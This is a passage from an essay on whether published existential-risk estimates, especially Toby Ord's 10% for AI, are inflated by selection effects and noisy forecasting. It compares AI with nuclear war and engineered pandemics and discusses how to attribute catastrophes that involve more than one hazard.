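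In June 2026, titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to measure how large the effect could be for existential risks. The simulation has three parts:

- There are 100 threats, and their true risks follow a power law. The smallest possible risk is 1 in 10 million, and a risk ten times as large is a tenth as common.
- An analyst estimates each one with a random lognormal error. One standard deviation is two steps, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 100.
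- The analyst ranks the estimates and picks the highest.

Over thousands of runs, the analyst overestimated the probability that the top threat would end humanity by a median factor of about 60,000. Typically, the analyst put it at about 1% when the true figure was around one in a million.

The largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. One standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so that error is a factor of about 100,000. The true risks differ by much less than that, so the threat with the largest upward error nearly always ranks first. If one standard deviation were a factor of three, the largest error would be a factor of only about 15.

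Dividing Ord's 10% for AI by 50,000 would give 1 in 500,000, only twice his figure for asteroids and comets. titotal does not recommend this adjustment, and says the true overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The calculated overestimate falls to about 1,000-fold with 10 threats instead of 100, and each step up in standard deviation multiplies it by about 100. A few combinations of assumptions produce no overestimate.

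Critics focused on those assumptions. In the discussion of titotal's post, dan.pandori objected that the true risks were too close together and the errors too large, so the choice of numbers fully explained the result. titotal then tried a wider spread of true risks and errors of 1.5 steps instead of two, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Jack_S objected that the model almost rules out a threat that really is large. Under the model's power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk of 10% or more is 100 × (1 in 10 million ÷ 10%), or 1 in 10,000. An analyst in this imaginary world who put a threat's risk that high would almost certainly be wrong, however good the evidence looked.

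titotal considers the power law the likeliest flaw in the argument. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but these describe how often large events of one kind happen compared with small ones. They don't show how the danger from AI compares with the danger from asteroids. The model also leaves out correlated errors, which would probably make the effect smaller.

If the errors in these lists were random, different lists would put different hazards first, but most put AI first. titotal suggests that the people who make the lists influence one another, and that an early overestimate spread from the first AI safety writers through the effective altruism movement. Jack_S replied that researchers with different backgrounds, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also came to worry about AI, and that evidence from actual AI systems has since accumulated.

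The tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had ties to effective altruism, also ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk, but their estimate was 26 times lower than Ord's. This is consistent with Ord's 10% being too high, but by a factor much smaller than 50,000.

### When one estimate is shakier than another

The curse doesn't necessarily change the ranking. The commenter MaxReith pointed out that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the risk with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the greatest risk, even though that estimate is too high. The ranking is in doubt only when some estimates are noisier than others.

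titotal ran a second simulation to test this, with 50 well-grounded threats and 50 speculative ones. The errors had a standard deviation of one step for the grounded threats and two for the speculative ones. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's ratio of AI to nuclear war is 100. titotal concludes that someone who finds AI estimates much less certain than nuclear ones could accept Ord's numbers and still think nuclear war the bigger threat.

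The usual correction moves each estimate towards a typical value, and moves noisier estimates further. Suppose serious hazards typically have a risk of 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of one step (a factor of ten). Suppose also that the error is two steps for the AI estimate and half a step, about a factor of three, for the nuclear war estimate.

weight on the estimate = (spread of true risks)² ÷ [(spread of true risks)² + (size of error)²]

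| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Steps above the typical risk | 4 | 2 |
| Weight on the estimate | 20% | 80% |
| Steps that remain after the correction | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Corrected median | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Corrected mean | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,500 |

Nuclear war ranks above AI, but only narrowly on the mean, which is the measure that matters here. AI's greater uncertainty raises its mean by making very high values more likely. If the nuclear errors were one step instead of half a step, nuclear war would still have the higher median, but AI would have the higher mean.

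The result also depends heavily on what counts as typical. If the typical risk is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the corrected means are about 2% for AI and 0.2% for nuclear war, which puts AI clearly first again. Another commenter, Jim Buhler, doubted that people have any starting expectation that covers such different causes. A typical risk is especially hard to define for a technology that might outperform humans at everything. Someone who groups AI with past technologies, none of which ended humanity, will correct Ord's figure much more than someone who compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species.

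bgarfinkel, the forum name of the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, noticed a related pattern in Ord's list: the hazards that cause most concern are also the hardest to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity's survival, he thinks it can be reasonable to give it something like a 10% chance. If that is a fair first guess, then learning the whole truth would make them less worried about nine times in ten. Astronomers have done this for asteroids, and nobody has been able to do it for AI. AI's place at the top may therefore partly reflect how little anyone has been able to rule out. But this doesn't show that 10% is too high, because a fair first guess already allows for the nine cases in which the worry turns out to be unfounded.

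### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases like an AI takeover. The second is to calculate from a theory, as scientists partly do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the people who build it. That leaves only the third, asking the sceptic to trust a forecaster because of their good record.

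They doubt that a forecasting record could ever be good enough. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. For a one-in-a-million danger, that forecaster would say 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Such rare events hardly affect anyone's score, so with a common scoring method it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart. A forecaster can therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still greatly exaggerate existential risks without anybody noticing.

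Narayanan and Kapoor expect exaggerated risk estimates to be common, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds that trying to sound humble can have the same effect. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might think it overconfident to put the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%, although the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

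Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later accepted that the figure was far too low. The stages were probably linked, so a candidate who survived one was likely to survive the next. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of many steps towards an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic can underestimate the risk in the same way.

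Narayanan and Kapoor see the problem as partly one of legitimacy. They think a government that restricts what people may do should be able to justify it, and a guess is a weak justification. They want policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

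Their argument weakens the case for putting AI first, but it does little to strengthen the case for the other hazards, because nobody has seen an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war end civilization either. Even plentiful data on smaller disasters doesn't help much, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 attacks, and the death tolls follow a clear trend. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. But the data span only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the trend would have to hold for another seven. A slight bend in it could make the estimate 1,000 times lower. Someone who rejects all such estimates has no basis for any ranking, including one that puts nuclear war or pandemics first.

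### When AI helps to cause a pandemic

Even with better estimates, some catastrophes would belong to two hazards at once. A cult might use an AI to design a pathogen, or an AI trying to seize power might release one. If 3.3 of AI's 10 percentage points come from catastrophes like these, an analyst who counts them under pandemics instead would put both hazards at 6.7%, even though the actual risks are the same.

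Ord's label, "unaligned AI", suggests counting a catastrophe under AI if the AI pursues its own aims, whatever weapon it uses, and under engineered pandemics if people choose to attack and the AI obeys. For the two risks to tie under that rule, a third of Ord's figure for AI would have to come from attacks that people planned. This seems unlikely, since his account of AI risk is mostly about systems that seize power. Moving one percentage point from the pandemic figure to AI would instead increase AI's lead from threefold to almost fivefold.

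Asking how much risk would disappear if a hazard did not exist avoids having to label a shared catastrophe as one hazard or the other. Ord uses this test for what he calls risk factors, which are conditions that make other dangers worse. A catastrophe that needs both a dangerous AI and a pathogen would not happen if either were missing, so it counts in full for both. If 3.3 points of AI's risk depend on pathogens, AI still ranks higher, because removing it would prevent 10 points of risk, while removing engineered pandemics would prevent 6.7. The two would tie if 6.7 of AI's 10 points depended on pathogens, which requires that an AI unable to use a pathogen have no other way of doing the same harm.

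For nuclear war to tie with AI, relabelling would have to move much more risk. Moving 4.95 percentage points from AI to nuclear war would leave both at 5.05%. Nuclear war would then have to cause nearly half of all AI catastrophes. With Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war, 99% of such wars would have to lead to an AI catastrophe. If the chance of war is 40%, as the inputs used by Denkenberger and colleagues imply, about one in eight wars would have to lead to one.

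### War as a cause of other catastrophes

Ord's figure for great-power war shows how much an estimate depends on what it includes. He estimates that eliminating the threat of such wars would reduce total existential risk by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for nuclear war counted separately. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the larger figure includes the benefits of closer cooperation and fewer weapons. Eliminating the threat would therefore reduce the risk somewhat even in a century when no such war would have happened anyway.

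By this measure, great-power war would equal engineered pandemics if it accounted for 20% of all existential risk, twice Ord's estimate of 10%. To equal AI, it would have to account for 60%.

Ord is wary of arguments that depend on one disaster following another. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. But the combined risk is larger when the second danger is already large. Suppose a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening and would raise the risk from AI from 10% to 15%. The chance of war would then add 5% × 5%, or 0.25 percentage points, to existential risk through AI alone. That is more than double Ord's total estimate for nuclear war, but only a fortieth of his estimate for AI.

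In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2020) agrees that current nuclear arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But he argues that countries in an all-out war would be much more likely to use their other weapons too, including pandemic pathogens, which the Soviet Union developed as a strategic weapon for such a war. Future drone swarms might also hunt down survivors in bunkers. Each weapon could weaken the defences against the others, since a country without power or hospitals can do little about an epidemic. Even if all of Ord's 3.3% risk from engineered pandemics came from pandemics caused by nuclear war, though, counting it under nuclear war would raise that figure to only 3.4%, about a third of AI's.

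In a later exchange, Shulman argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, so in his view studies of nuclear winter and extinction do not cover most of the danger. A war that destroyed Russia, most of NATO and the factories that supply their computer chips could leave China to dominate the development of powerful AI. He thinks this would considerably raise the chance that one dictator's values become permanent. Such a war could also end international cooperation and undo features of liberal democracy that might not return. Shulman still thinks that Ord's estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war is too high, and that concern for future generations favours work on AI.

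One reply was that most of the risk of permanent dictatorship probably doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening first. Losing chip factories in a war might also delay powerful AI and give people longer to make it safe. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so a war might not raise the risk from AI at all.

The ceiling also applies to indirect harm, so with Ord's 5% chance of war, nuclear war could account for at most half as much risk as AI. If the chance of war is 40%, a quarter of full-scale wars would have to cause an existential catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened for nuclear war to match AI. That share lies between Denkenberger and colleagues' two average estimates of how much of humanity's potential a war would destroy, 7% and 42%, the higher of which includes indirect effects. But removing AI would also remove any of the harm from nuclear war that comes through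 AI. If all of that harm came through AI, nuclear war could match AI only if almost no AI catastrophe would happen without a nuclear war first.
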